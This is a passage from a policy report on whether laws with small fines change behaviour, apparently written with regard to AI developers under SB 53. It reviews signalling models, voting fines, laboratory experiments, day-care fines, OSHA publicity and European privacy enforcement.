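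Now suppose the law requires a strict outside audit. A careful developer already does most of the work, so passing costs it $5 million, while a careless one would have to spend $30 million on tests and repairs. After these costs, the careful developer gains $15 million by passing. The careless one would lose $10 million, so it prefers to pay a small fine. Customers can then tell the two apart by whether they passed the audit.

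| Duty | Expected penalty | Careful developer | Careless developer | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | None or small | Complies | Complies | Nothing |
| Pass a strict audit | $500,000 | Complies | Doesn't comply | Which developers are careful |
| Pass a strict audit | $25 million | Complies | Complies | Nothing |

The small fine preserves the signal, but the public would be safer with the large one, because careless developers would then spend $30 million on safety. With the small fine they stay careless, and the law helps only if customers care enough to switch to safer developers. A catastrophe would also hurt people who aren't customers and have no part in that choice.

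Lenient auditors can also easily spoil the signal. If a careless developer could find one and pass for $8 million, it would, and customers would again learn nothing. This is one reason it matters that Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

### Laws that push people away

A law can also drive people away from the values it expresses. In *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs*, Carbonara and colleagues model a population whose members hold one of five views about a kind of behaviour, from 1 (the most permissive) to 5 (the strictest). The law pulls people towards its position and other people pull them towards theirs, one step at a time. The further someone's view is from the law, the more weight they give to other people's opinions, because a law that seems wrong gets people talking.

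The following example uses one of the settings from the paper and invented shares of the population. Suppose 45 percent of people hold view 2, 30 percent are more permissive and 25 percent are stricter. For someone at view 2, the tendency to become stricter is

1.4 + *w* × 0.25²

and the tendency to become more permissive is

1 + *w* × 0.30²

The 1.4 is larger than the 1 because a new, stricter law adds its own pull. The weight on other people's opinions, *w*, is 8 plus 3 for every step between the person's view and the law. With a moderate law at 3, *w* is 11, and the tendency towards strictness (2.09) is larger than the tendency away from it (1.99), so the law draws people towards it. With a strict law at 5, *w* is 17, and the tendency away from strictness is larger (2.53 against 2.46), because the law gets people arguing so much that the permissive side wins.

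In Carbonara and colleagues' simulations, a law that jumps straight to 5 leaves a norm near 2 roughly where it was, but a legislator who starts at 3 or 4 and moves to 5 later can bring the norm along. Their *Inexpressive Law* (2010) goes further, arguing that a law at odds with stubborn norms can push a society's values away from those the law expresses and divide a society that used to agree. These results come from models whose settings the researchers chose, so they show that a backlash is possible but not how often it happens.

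A heavy penalty, like a strict rule, can provoke protest. *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox* describes a student who built a search engine for music files and paid $12,000 to settle with the American recording industry. Internet users who disliked the case raised enough money to cover the settlement. The paper argues that when a law has little expressive power, raising the penalty can provoke enough protest to increase violations. A law that people consider too lenient doesn't carry this risk, and may even lead them to punish offenders themselves.

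This is a reasonable argument for starting with small fines. It applies less clearly to frontier AI developers, because New York's legislators found that the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks. A law so close to existing practice is unlikely to cause a backlash, but there is also less behaviour for it to change.

### What each explanation predicts

Many of these explanations predict that compliance will rise after a new law with a small fine, so a rise alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Looking at what happens when one feature of the law changes is more useful. If compliance jumps when a legislature raises only the fine, deterrence is a strong candidate, though people may also have taken the higher fine as a sign that the harm is serious. If compliance continues after repeal, simple deterrence can't be the whole explanation, unless companies expect the law to return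 or other penalties remain. In the table, higher detection means that the state catches more breaches, and publicity means that more people know about the rule and about who follows it.

| Explanation | Larger fine | Higher detection | More publicity | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Compliance rises once the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Compliance rises in the same way | Little effect, unless it changes the perceived chance or size of a penalty | Compliance falls wherever a breach pays |
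| Coordination | Little effect | Little effect, unless it makes companies more confident that rivals will comply | Large effect, because everyone must know that everyone else knows the rule | Compliance lasts while companies expect others to continue |
| News about approval | Unclear: a low fine may suggest that most people comply willingly | Compliance rises if the public learns about breaches | Large effect | Compliance falls if people take repeal as a change in public opinion |
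| News about danger | Compliance rises, because people infer greater harm | Little effect | Large effect on people who didn't know the risk | Compliance lasts unless people take repeal as a sign of safety |
| Changed values | Little effect, or a backlash if the fine seems unjust | Little effect | Gradual rise in compliance | Compliance lasts |
| Respect for law | Little effect if the fine seems fair | Little effect | Compliance rises if people see that the process was fair | Compliance falls, because the duty is gone |
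| Company's signal | Careless companies comply too, so compliance reveals less | Same as a larger fine, if it raises the expected penalty enough | Large effect, because compliance that nobody sees reveals nothing | Careful companies continue if customers still reward them |

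## Have token fines changed behaviour where they were tested?

Token fines have raised compliance among people who mostly obeyed a rule already and among people who had voted for it. In other tests they did little, or their effect faded within a few rounds of an experiment. In the most famous field study, a small fine made behaviour worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from voters, students and parents. The best evidence on companies is about publicity, and it is stronger than the evidence for small fines.

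### Switzerland's fines for not voting

The best test outside a laboratory comes from Switzerland, where some cantons (the country's 26 states) used to require people to vote and fined nonvoters a few francs. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk 2004) uses the fact that cantons dropped the rule at different times. In 1951, five cantons had a voting duty with a fine, eight had a duty without one, and thirteen had no duty. Four of the five later abolished the duty and the fine, while Schaffhausen kept them.

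Funk compared turnout in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. She controlled for lasting differences between cantons, national swings from one election to the next, and changes in population, age, education and unemployment. Abolishing the duty to vote lowered turnout by about 10 percentage points on average, or about 6 when she gave larger cantons more weight. The ranges in the table come from these two ways of weighting the cantons. The effect varied a lot between cantons.

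| Canton | Duty abolished | Fine | Fall in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 1971 | 2–4 francs | 16–18 points |
| St. Gallen | 1979 | 2–5 francs | 7–11 points |
| Thurgau | 1985 | 1 franc | 5–8 points |
| Zurich | 1985 | 1 franc at first, 5–10 francs by the end | 1–2 points, not statistically significant |

A franc was worth about 70 US cents when Funk wrote, so the loss of the financial incentive is unlikely to explain the fall in turnout. She checked this against postal voting, which cantons also introduced at different times. Voting by post saves a trip to the polling station, and most people value that at more than a franc, but it had no significant effect on turnout. If people didn't respond to that saving, they probably didn't respond to the end of a tiny fine either.

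The effect was largest where most people already voted. In Aargau, turnout was about 80 percent before the duty ended, compared with 40 to 50 percent in the other three cantons. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's argument that a breach looks worst when nearly everyone complies. It fits less well with the idea that laws permanently change people's values, because Aargau had required voting since 1885. If 86 years of legal duty had taught citizens to value voting for its own sake, turnout should have fallen less.

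The main rival explanation is that cantons dropped the duty to vote because people had already stopped voting. This is a problem for St. Gallen, where turnout fell sharply before the law changed. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-run trend, the estimated fall in turnout was still about 14 points in Aargau but only half a point in St. Gallen. She warned that including these trends leaves very little variation to study, so the smaller effects might be real but impossible to detect.

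The result depends heavily on one canton, Aargau. Without it, the estimate that gives more weight to larger cantons falls to about 3 points and is no longer statistically significant. Aargau also ended its voting duty in 1971, the year Swiss women gained the right to vote in national elections. Funk's method removes any effect of that change that was the same across the country, but not an effect specific to Aargau.

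Even in Aargau, the duty and the fine ended together, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from the fine. Funk thought the fine might have helped in ways unrelated to its cost. Non-voters got a bill every year that reminded them of the duty, and the officials who collected the money knew who hadn't voted.

### Rules that people vote for

The Swiss voting duty was generations old, but Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested new rules with mild penalties. They had 102 students at the University of St. Gallen play a public good game, a standard experiment in which each player does best by keeping their money but the group does best if everyone shares.

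Each student in a group of three received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot returned half a point to every member of the group, so if everyone gave all 20, each finished with 30. But whatever the others did, a student finished 10 points better off by giving nothing than by giving all 20. The rule was to give all 20 points, and anyone who gave less paid a fine. A mild fine of 4 points was too small to cancel the 10-point gain, while a severe fine of 14 points was large enough.

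The experimenters imposed the rule on some students and let others decide on it by majority vote. The table shows the average share of their points that students gave.

| Fine for giving less than 20 points | Experimenters imposed the rule | Group voted for the rule | Group voted against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

An imposed mild fine made no statistically significant difference, but only 42 students took part in that half of the experiment, so it could have missed a modest effect. The same fine worked much better when the group had chosen it, though still far less well than the severe fine.

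Groups that voted for the rule might have contained more generous people. Tyran and Feld could check this because they had asked each student in advance what they would give under every possible result. Students who voted for the mild fine gave 62 percent if it passed and 17 percent if it failed. Those who voted against it gave 68 percent and 23 percent. Both groups gave far more when the fine passed, so the generosity of its supporters doesn't explain the difference.

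The vote seems to have worked by changing what students expected of each other. Students expected the other two to give about 25 percent of their points if neither had voted for the mild fine, and about 95 percent if both had. Students who expected more from others also gave more themselves. This supports the idea that people can learn from a law what others will do, but here they learned it from the vote, and not from the same fine when it was imposed. A company's public support for a bill might reassure its rivals in a similar way, though it commits the company to much less than a vote that could bind it.

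Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025), in *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, tested a rule with no fine. They had 480 people compete in pairs at counting zeroes in tables of numbers. The winner could then take up to 10 points from the loser without punishment. Before learning who had won, some participants voted in groups of six on whether to allow the winner to take what they deserved.

Winners took 5.8 points on average when there was no vote and 6.2 when the experimenters kept the result secret. When they announced the result, winners took 4.7 points, and the share who took nothing rose from 13 to 25 percent. The fall from 5.8 was only marginally significant. Announcing the result mainly affected people who would have taken little anyway and had hardly any effect on those inclined to take a lot. The number of people who had voted to allow taking also made little difference, which is odd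 if the winners were following majority opinion.

### Rules with almost no enforcement

Tyran and Feld's imposed rule may have failed because it required people to contribute everything. Other experiments have varied the required contribution while keeping the penalty equally weak. For *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (2007), Galbiati and Vertova had 108 students at the University of Siena play a public good game in groups of six. The rule required each student to give at least 0, 4 or 16 of their 20 tokens, depending on the session.

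Students had a 1 in 12 chance of being checked. Those who had given less than the minimum then lost 1.2 tokens for each token they were short, and those who had given more gained 1.2 for each extra one. On average, this added only 0.1 tokens to the return from giving a token. The common pot returned another 0.3, so each token given still cost the student 0.6. The incentive was the same in every session, so a student who cared only about money would have given nothing, whatever the rule required.

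Yet the required amount clearly affected what students gave, partly by changing what they expected from others. But Galbiati and Vertova also asked students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group, and those answers differed between sessions too. So the rule seems to have also changed how much students wanted to cooperate. In *How laws affect behavior* (2014), they found that a required minimum had a sizeable effect even without any penalty, and that weak penalties strengthened the effect.

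But the effect may not last. Galbiati and Vertova concluded in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games* (2008) that a required minimum can't sustain cooperation over time by itself. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch found the same problem in *Asymmetric obligations* (2011), where 156 students in Bonn played in fixed pairs for ten rounds and saw their partner's choice after each one. The rule required some students to give 80 of their 100 units and others to give 20. A student who was required to give 80 but gave nothing gained 32 units and faced an expected fine of 8.

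In the first round, pairs with the high requirement gave 150 units between them and pairs with the low one gave 106. Over all ten rounds the averages were 117 and 103, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. By the last round, about half of the students required to give 80 gave less than 20, compared with about 30 percent of those with the low requirement. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that breaking a rule feels equally bad however far someone falls short, so someone who has already broken a demanding rule may as well break it completely.

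Some students also had partners with a different requirement. Those who had to give 80 units gave about 75 in the first round whether their partner had to give 80 or only 20. If the rule had worked by changing what students expected from their partners, the partner's requirement should have affected how much they gave. This points to a personal reluctance to disobey, while Tyran and Feld's voting results point to expectations about others. Both may be at work, since people can learn much more about what others intend to do from a vote than from an imposed rule.

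A token fine may still change behaviour more than a rule alone. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch cite earlier experiments by Galbiati and Vertova in which a requirement with no incentive had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 result. They also report that in Funk's published version (2007), ending the duty to vote significantly reduced turnout only in cantons that had fined non-voters. This suggests that a very small fine shows people that a duty is real.

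### Sharp legal lines

Changes in behaviour don't show whether a law has changed what people think is acceptable. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, measured this directly by asking about conduct just inside and just outside a legal limit. Driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.079 percent is almost exactly as dangerous as driving with 0.081 percent, but only the second is illegal where the limit is 0.08. If people judge the second driver much more harshly, the law is probably the reason.

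They described such cases to participants in Britain and China and, to measure the social norm, paid them for judging accurately how others would rate the behaviour. Ratings dropped sharply at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and carrying undeclared cash into a country. The drop was weak or absent for drink driving and speeding. Arbitrary limits unrelated to the law produced no drop. The published version (2023) covered 7,000 people and added the United States, and Goerges, Lane and colleagues confirmed the main result with about 4,000 people online.

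Participants also rated someone just over the line as less honest, trustworthy and altruistic than someone just under it. So a clear legal line lets people draw conclusions about whoever crosses it, as the signalling explanation of compliance requires. The researchers found some evidence that the law had more influence when people saw a breach as deliberate and thought the police could detect it. Outsiders can see that a company has crossed a line when it misses a legal deadline for publishing a document, but not when it tests its product a little less thoroughly than it should.

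The study measures opinions about behaviour, and people often do things they expect others to disapprove of. It also doesn't test token fines, because some of the offences carry heavy penalties. It shows that laws can shape norms, but not that a law with a tiny penalty would do so equally well.

### When a small fine made things worse

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75 shekels.

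Parents came late more often after the fine was introduced. The six centres that charged it had averaged 8 late arrivals a week beforehand and averaged about 16 while it was in force. They dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and late arrivals averaged nearly 19 a week in the last four weeks. The four centres that never charged a fine averaged 10 a week at the start and about 8 at the end.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said their data couldn't rule out either:

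- **The fine was news.** The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late. They might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, until the fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they would face.
- **The fine turned a favour into a purchase.** Parents had seen the teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't take advantage. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

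In the first explanation, parents weigh costs and benefits and have learned that the penalty is lower than they feared. Only the second explanation is crowding out, in which a fine weakens people's moral or social reasons to comply. Companies don't usually think of obeying a regulator as returning a favour, so they have less of that kind of motive to lose. But a company can see from a legal cap exactly how large the fine can get, and it might relax if it had feared something worse.

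A commenter on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) questioned the study, pointing out that lateness varied a lot between centres and from week to week, and that four weeks might be too short to establish what was normal for each. Gneezy and Rustichini also left out two centres with incomplete records.

Random variation is still an unlikely explanation. Lateness increased more in each of the six centres with a fine than in any of the four without one. If the fine had no effect, choosing six centres at random would produce that pattern one time in 210. But ten centres in one part of one city can't show how common the effect is.

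*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) repeated the experiment with the same fine, again in ten centres. This time the researchers tracked each family and made changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested, including getting the managers' agreement that he could phone them about the study. Lateness rose again, and it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

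The same blog commenter also found a replication by other researchers, who used online surveys instead of real day-care centres. Their participants said they would be late less often if there was a fine and went back to their earlier answers once it ended. The fine barely weakened their social reasons for being on time. People may not do what they say in a survey, so this doesn't refute the original result. But nobody outside the original team appears to have reproduced that result among real parents.

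Evidence of crowding out elsewhere is mixed. Zurich raised its fine for not voting from 1 franc to as much as 10, and Funk found that turnout was lower when the fine was higher. She thought citizens might have stopped feeling guilty once they were paying a real price, but considered the result too speculative to report in full. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010), a laboratory study, found that legal penalties partly replaced the penalties people imposed on each other, but compliance still rose overall and enforcing the rule cost less.

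### Do these results apply to companies?

None of these experiments tested companies, and there are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to them. Guilt and the wish to do one's share explain much of what the students did, but a manager who gives up profit to follow a badly enforced rule has to justify that to shareholders. Companies also make the same decisions year after year while watching their rivals, much like the students in Bonn, whose contributions fell over ten rounds.

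The fines were also larger than they look. Tyran and Feld's mild fine was 40 percent of what a student gained by breaking the rule, and the average fine in Bonn was 25 percent of the gain. In the earlier example of a model released early, the expected penalty was 1 percent of the gain. Few laboratory results apply to a fine that small.

The evidence that companies respond to publicity is much better. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects US workplaces for hazards. In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. An earlier release, about a Georgia poultry plant with $73,275 in penalties, had prompted a local newspaper story the same day.

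The cutoff allowed Johnson to separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties was fined almost the same amount as one with $39,000, and the two are probably alike in other ways, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so companies couldn't aim to stay just below it. If nearby workplaces behaved better after penalties just above the cutoff than after penalties just below it, the likely reason is the publicity.

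An OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Those workplaces also had fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork. In the published version (2020), Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

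Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction. Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, where staff could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Johnson also considered whether press releases made managers think an inspection was more likely, which would be ordinary deterrence, but that doesn't easily explain why only areas with strong unions improved. According to an American Economic Association article about the study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective, though workers might use social media instead.

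The workplace safety results are evidence that reputational sanctions can change conduct. Under these sanctions, a company loses something when others react to a published breach. The results don't show that a law can change a company's conduct just by stating a norm. The safety rules existed before 2009, and many employers near the publicised workplaces broke them until they saw what could happen to a company that was caught.

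The fine still mattered because it determined which cases became news. Johnson also describes research by Shimshack and Ward, which found that US Environmental Protection Agency inspections substantially reduced violations across the state when they ended in a fine, but had no detectable effect when they didn't. A company that hears about a fine learns that the regulator is willing to act, which it wouldn't learn from a warning letter. A small fine might therefore be useful as long as the regulator imposes it and people hear about it.

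### Which predictions hold up

The table compares the predictions from the previous section with this evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty larger than the gain produces compliance | Tyran and Feld's severe fine raised giving from 30 to 93 percent | Firm for students |
| Compliance falls after repeal | Turnout fell in Aargau, according to Funk | Moderate for voters who mostly complied, weak for others |
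| News about what others will do raises compliance | Giving rose when groups voted for a mild fine | Fairly firm for rules that people choose, weak for imposed rules |
| A rule changes people's values, so compliance lasts | The required amount changed students' willingness to give, but the effect faded in Bonn | Weak |
| A low fine can reduce compliance | Gneezy and Rustichini found this among parents twice | Moderate for parents, untested for companies |
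| Publicity raises compliance | Johnson found far fewer violations near publicised workplaces | Firm for companies whose workers can respond |

None of these studies tested whether careful companies use compliance to stand out from careless ones, or how a company responds to a new law whose fine it could easily afford, which is the situation AI developers face under SB 53. The laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect that companies will comply well at first, particularly with modest and specific duties, and then comply less if they see rivals breaking the rules without consequences.

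## What did privacy law achieve while its fines were small?

For more than twenty years, European regulators enforced privacy law with fines that amounted to a few minutes' revenue for the largest companies. Many companies ignored the rules, and many that obeyed did only the paperwork. Some large companies did much more, but their privacy officers attributed this mainly to bad publicity, staff representatives and professional peers. In the United States, laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches seem to have reduced identity theft a little, although several states capped the penalties at trivial sums.

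### Enforcement under the 1995 Directive

The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995 to protect personal data and to let it move freely between member states. A directive takes effect through national laws, so each country had its own regulator and its own maximum fines.

| Country | Maximum fine under the old law | How the regulator used it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £500,000 | Imposed the maximum on Equifax and Facebook, both in autumn 2018 |
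| France | €150,000 for a first offence, doubled for a repeat | Imposed the maximum on Google in January 2014, its largest fine until then |
| Germany | €50,000 for not appointing a privacy officer | Rarely came near the maximum |
| Spain | €300,000 for a serious violation | Fined companies often enough that some budgeted for it |

Regulators were slow to use even these powers. *Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) cites a legal commentator who dated Europe's first significant enforcement actions to the mid-2000s, more than thirty years after its first data protection laws. Some regulators had no power to punish anyone. In Britain, Facebook was only the second company to receive the maximum fine, a month after Equifax, according to Decision Marketing's *Facebook finally hit with maximum £500,000 data fine*.

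German law required any company with more than nine employees processing personal data by computer to appoint an independent privacy officer. One of these officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that more than half of companies didn't have one. He thought a company would get into trouble only after a real disaster, such as a data leak. The fine would then start at about €10,000, he said, "and who cares?"

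The European Commission wrote in its *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive* (2003) that regulators had too little money and gave enforcement a low priority, that people seemed to know little about their rights, and that compliance was "very patchy". It admitted that good information on compliance was hard to get and that it was relying partly on anecdotes. The Commission's Impact Assessment Board, commenting on the *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011), noted that the Directive had not prevented uneven national rules or widespread public worry about privacy.

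The deterrence model predicts low compliance when checks are rare and fines are small. Compliance was patchy, but an expected penalty close to zero can't explain why anyone complied.

### Google's €150,000 fine and its home page

By January 2014, the French regulator, the CNIL, had spent almost two years arguing with Google about its privacy policy. The CNIL found that Google didn't tell users clearly enough what it did with their data and had no legal basis for combining all the information it held on them across its services. It fined Google €150,000, the maximum for a first offence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google served maximum fine by French data protection authority*. *Google appeals French fine* (AFP, 2014) called this tiny for a group that had taken in $15 billion in one quarter, which works out to more than the fine every two minutes.

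The CNIL also ordered Google to announce the penalty on its French home page for 48 hours. Google appealed and asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend the announcement in the meantime. Suspending the announcement mattered more than suspending the fine, because a court could later refund the €150,000 but couldn't undo the publicity. The court refused on 7 February. Five days later, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Google France published CNIL's fine on its homepage* (2014) that the announcement had appeared.

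Kadar (2014), a lawyer writing on the blog of the firm Reed Smith, asked why Google was working so hard to reverse a penalty that was financially "bearable". Google may have been embarrassed. The policy may also have been worth far more to it than the fine, since losing the case could have forced it to stop combining data. Google may also have been concerned about regulators in four other EU countries, who were still investigating, as EDRi noted in *Google fined by French and Spanish data protection authorities* (2014). A company that cared only about money might have appealed for either of the last two reasons.

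The announcement is the only change at Google that clearly resulted from the penalty. Google had refused to alter the policy before the fine, and its first move afterwards was to defend itself in court, although this was the third finding against it in three months. Inside Privacy's *Google fined by the CNIL for privacy breaches* (2014) reports that Spain's regulator had fined Google €900,000 only weeks earlier for three serious violations, and that the Dutch regulator had ruled against it without imposing a fine. A company can dislike bad publicity and still keep the practice that caused it if the practice earns enough.

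### Facebook's £500,000 fine

In October 2018, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Facebook £500,000 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which that political consultancy obtained data about millions of Facebook users. According to TechRadar's *Facebook slapped with six-figure fine in UK over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2018), Facebook could earn the money back in seven minutes.

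The ICO's main findings covered 2007 to 2014, according to National Technology's *ICO fines Facebook £500,000* (2018). If Facebook stopped sharing data so freely in 2014, the 2018 fine can't have been the cause. The prospect of a fine is also an unlikely cause, because the ICO had never imposed the maximum on anyone by 2014.

The fine couldn't do much to deter later breaches either. The ICO had to use the law in force when the breaches happened, which Parliament had replaced in May 2018. Anyone who broke the rules after that already faced a maximum fine of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

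In its penalty notice, quoted in Bird & Bird's *Facebook Cambridge Analytica monetary penalty*, the ICO said that without the legal limit it would have been "reasonable and proportionate to impose a higher penalty". Saying so was sensible for a regulator with a low cap, because in Bénabou and Tirole's model people may take a small penalty as a sign that the harm was small, and the ICO was telling them that it wasn't. But the scandal had been in the news for months, so Facebook's customers and investors probably learned little from the fine.

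### Fines of up to 4 percent of turnover

The new law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applied across the EU from May 2018, and Britain supplemented it with its own Act. It looks like an ideal test of deterrence because it raised the maximum fine so much. By TechRadar's estimate, Facebook's maximum rose from £500,000 to about £1.4 billion, or 2,800 times as much. If Facebook had expected a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty would have risen from £25,000 to £70 million. If small fines were the main reason for patchy compliance, compliance should have improved sharply after 2018.

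The difficulty is that the fines were only one of many changes. Kuner (2012) listed the others in the draft that the Commission published that year:

- Companies with more than 250 employees would have to appoint a privacy officer.
- Companies would have to report security breaches to regulators and to the people affected.
- They would have to build data protection into the design of their products.
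- People would gain new rights, including a "right to be forgotten".
- Regulators would get more money, more independence and stronger powers.

Legislators revised the details before the law took effect, but most of these ideas survived. Each could have improved compliance even if the fines had stayed small. For example, better-funded regulators can catch more offenders, and breach reports create publicity, as OSHA's press releases did. A simple comparison of companies before and after 2018 can't separate these effects from the effect of larger fines.

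Counts of breach reports and complaints would also be misleading measures of what the law achieved. Companies reported more breaches once they had to, whether or not their security had improved. People may complain more when they have just learned of new rights, even if companies are treating them better.

Surveys of companies don't reliably show what the law achieved. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, surveyed those members for *The GDPR's First Six Years* (2024), which describes both benefits and continuing difficulties. Organisations that join a privacy think tank are probably more careful about privacy than most, and they may credit the law with things they would have done anyway.

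Still, after two decades of small fines, legislators multiplied them by thousands, which suggests they thought the old fines had failed. Comparing countries under the old law gives better evidence of what small fines can do, because maximum fines were low everywhere but enforcement varied.

### What moved companies in four countries

Between 2008 and 2012, Bamberger and Mulligan held more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe with people in charge of privacy at large companies, mostly officers whom experts had named as leaders in the field. Their article covers the United States, Germany, Spain and France. Their later paper, *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, describes almost a hundred interviews in five countries.

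The strongest privacy programmes were in Germany and the United States. Privacy officers there were senior managers who regularly dealt with the board, and most had trained staff in each business unit to catch problems while a product was still being designed. The similarity is surprising because Germany had a detailed data protection law and the United States had no general privacy law. American companies answered mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. French and Spanish companies, whose national laws implemented the same EU Directive as Germany's, mostly treated privacy as a job for a small legal team.

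Spain had the toughest enforcement of the three European countries, and its fines got companies' attention. One Spanish officer said companies hired data protection staff mainly because they were going to be fined. But the fines mostly led to compliance on paper. Another officer said a company with ten million customers was bound to slip up somewhere, so it set money aside for fines and paid them "like a tax". A third officer's dashboard put their company's compliance at 82 percent, and the company accepted the remaining 18 percent as risk.

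This is the expected-penalty model at work inside a company. It also resembles the Haifa day-care centres, where parents may have come to treat a fine as a price. Many of the officers thought unions and consumer groups were using privacy complaints to win unrelated disputes, which probably made it harder for them to see the law as fair. None of this shows how companies would respond to very large fines, because even Spain's were small for a large company.

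Germany had required companies to appoint privacy officers for decades, and many companies had grudgingly complied by hiring an outside lawyer. The officers said their budgets and influence had grown only in recent years, though the duty had not changed. They credited new rules on disclosing breaches, a series of public scandals, and the works councils, the elected staff bodies that must agree to how a company monitors employees. This fits Johnson's finding that American workplaces responded to press releases about safety violations only in areas with strong unions.

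German privacy law stated the norm clearly for decades without changing much, but its duty to appoint a data protection officer still mattered because the law made the officer independent and hard to dismiss. When the scandals came, companies with an internal officer already had someone who could cite them when asking the board for money.

France is the clearest comparison because its maximum fine stayed at €150,000 while enforcement changed. A law of March 2011 let the CNIL publicise its inspections and penalties, and the number of inspections grew by half in 2012. French officers said that their companies were starting to take privacy more seriously. More inspections also raised the chance of a fine, but the fines were too small for this to explain much of the change. If a company's chance of paying the maximum had risen from 10 to 15 percent, its expected penalty would have risen by only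 €7,500.

Several French officers described the CNIL's 2010 decision against Acadomia, a private tutoring company, as a turning point. It was a published warning with no fine, but the press covered it widely. An officer at another company warned the chief executive about the risk of similar publicity, and the chief executive agreed to pay for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the software's comment fields.

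These interviews have serious limits. Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies with a good reputation for privacy, so ordinary companies probably did less. Privacy officers gain status from scandals, so they may overrate the effect of scandals. The researchers studied how companies organised their privacy work, not how well they protected data, and called their lessons tentative.

They also argue that vague laws worked better than precise ones. They say companies unsure what the law required had to develop their own expertise and listen to critics, while Spain's long list of security measures encouraged companies to sign a promise to comply and think no further about privacy. Schwitters, however, expected precise laws to send the stronger signal. Both could be right, since a precise rule makes it easy to see who has done the minimum, while a vague one leaves outsiders room to demand more if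 they care enough to do so. In France, where few outside groups took part in debates about corporate privacy, officers reported no such pressure.

### Laws that make companies admit data breaches

Officers in Germany and the United States said that breach-notification laws had strengthened their position. These laws require a company that loses personal data to tell the people affected. California passed the first, and by the end of 2009, 45 states had one. Many set no maximum penalty, but Arizona and Arkansas capped penalties at $10,000, Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000, and Florida at $500,000.

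Companies had a financial incentive to hide breaches. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach that it disclosed in 2007, more than 350 times Florida's cap. Yet the number of reported breaches rose as states passed these laws, so many companies were disclosing breaches that they would previously have hidden, though nobody can count how many others stayed silent. The main reason can't have been fear of the fine, but it might have been fear of being found out, because stolen data often leads to fraud that banks can trace, and some states let customers sue.

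*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested whether state breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft. States adopted the laws at different times, so the study compared changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that didn't yet. It used reports that victims made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and the rate of other fraud.

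Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach notification laws reduced identity theft by 5.7 percent on average, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 percent. The journal version of their paper put the figure at 6.1 percent. An earlier analysis, with data only up to 2007, found a fall of just 2 percent, as the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. These numbers look small partly because most identity theft has nothing to do with companies. In the surveys that the researchers cite, victims traced 12 to 35 percent of cases to businesses.

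The laws could have worked by making companies improve their security or by prompting customers to protect themselves, and the study can't separate the two. Customers seem to have done little. Fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and in a separate survey 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. That makes better security a plausible explanation for much of the fall, though the researchers had no direct measure of security.

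Companies may have feared more damage to their reputations than they suffered. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by an average of 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a breach, and the fall didn't last. TJ Maxx's quarterly profits were up 47 percent a year after it disclosed its breach. If managers learned from such cases that customers soon forget, the laws should have lost some of their force. There is a hint of this in Romanosky and colleagues' results, which show a clear fall in identity theft about a year after a state adopted its law but no significant effect six months after that.

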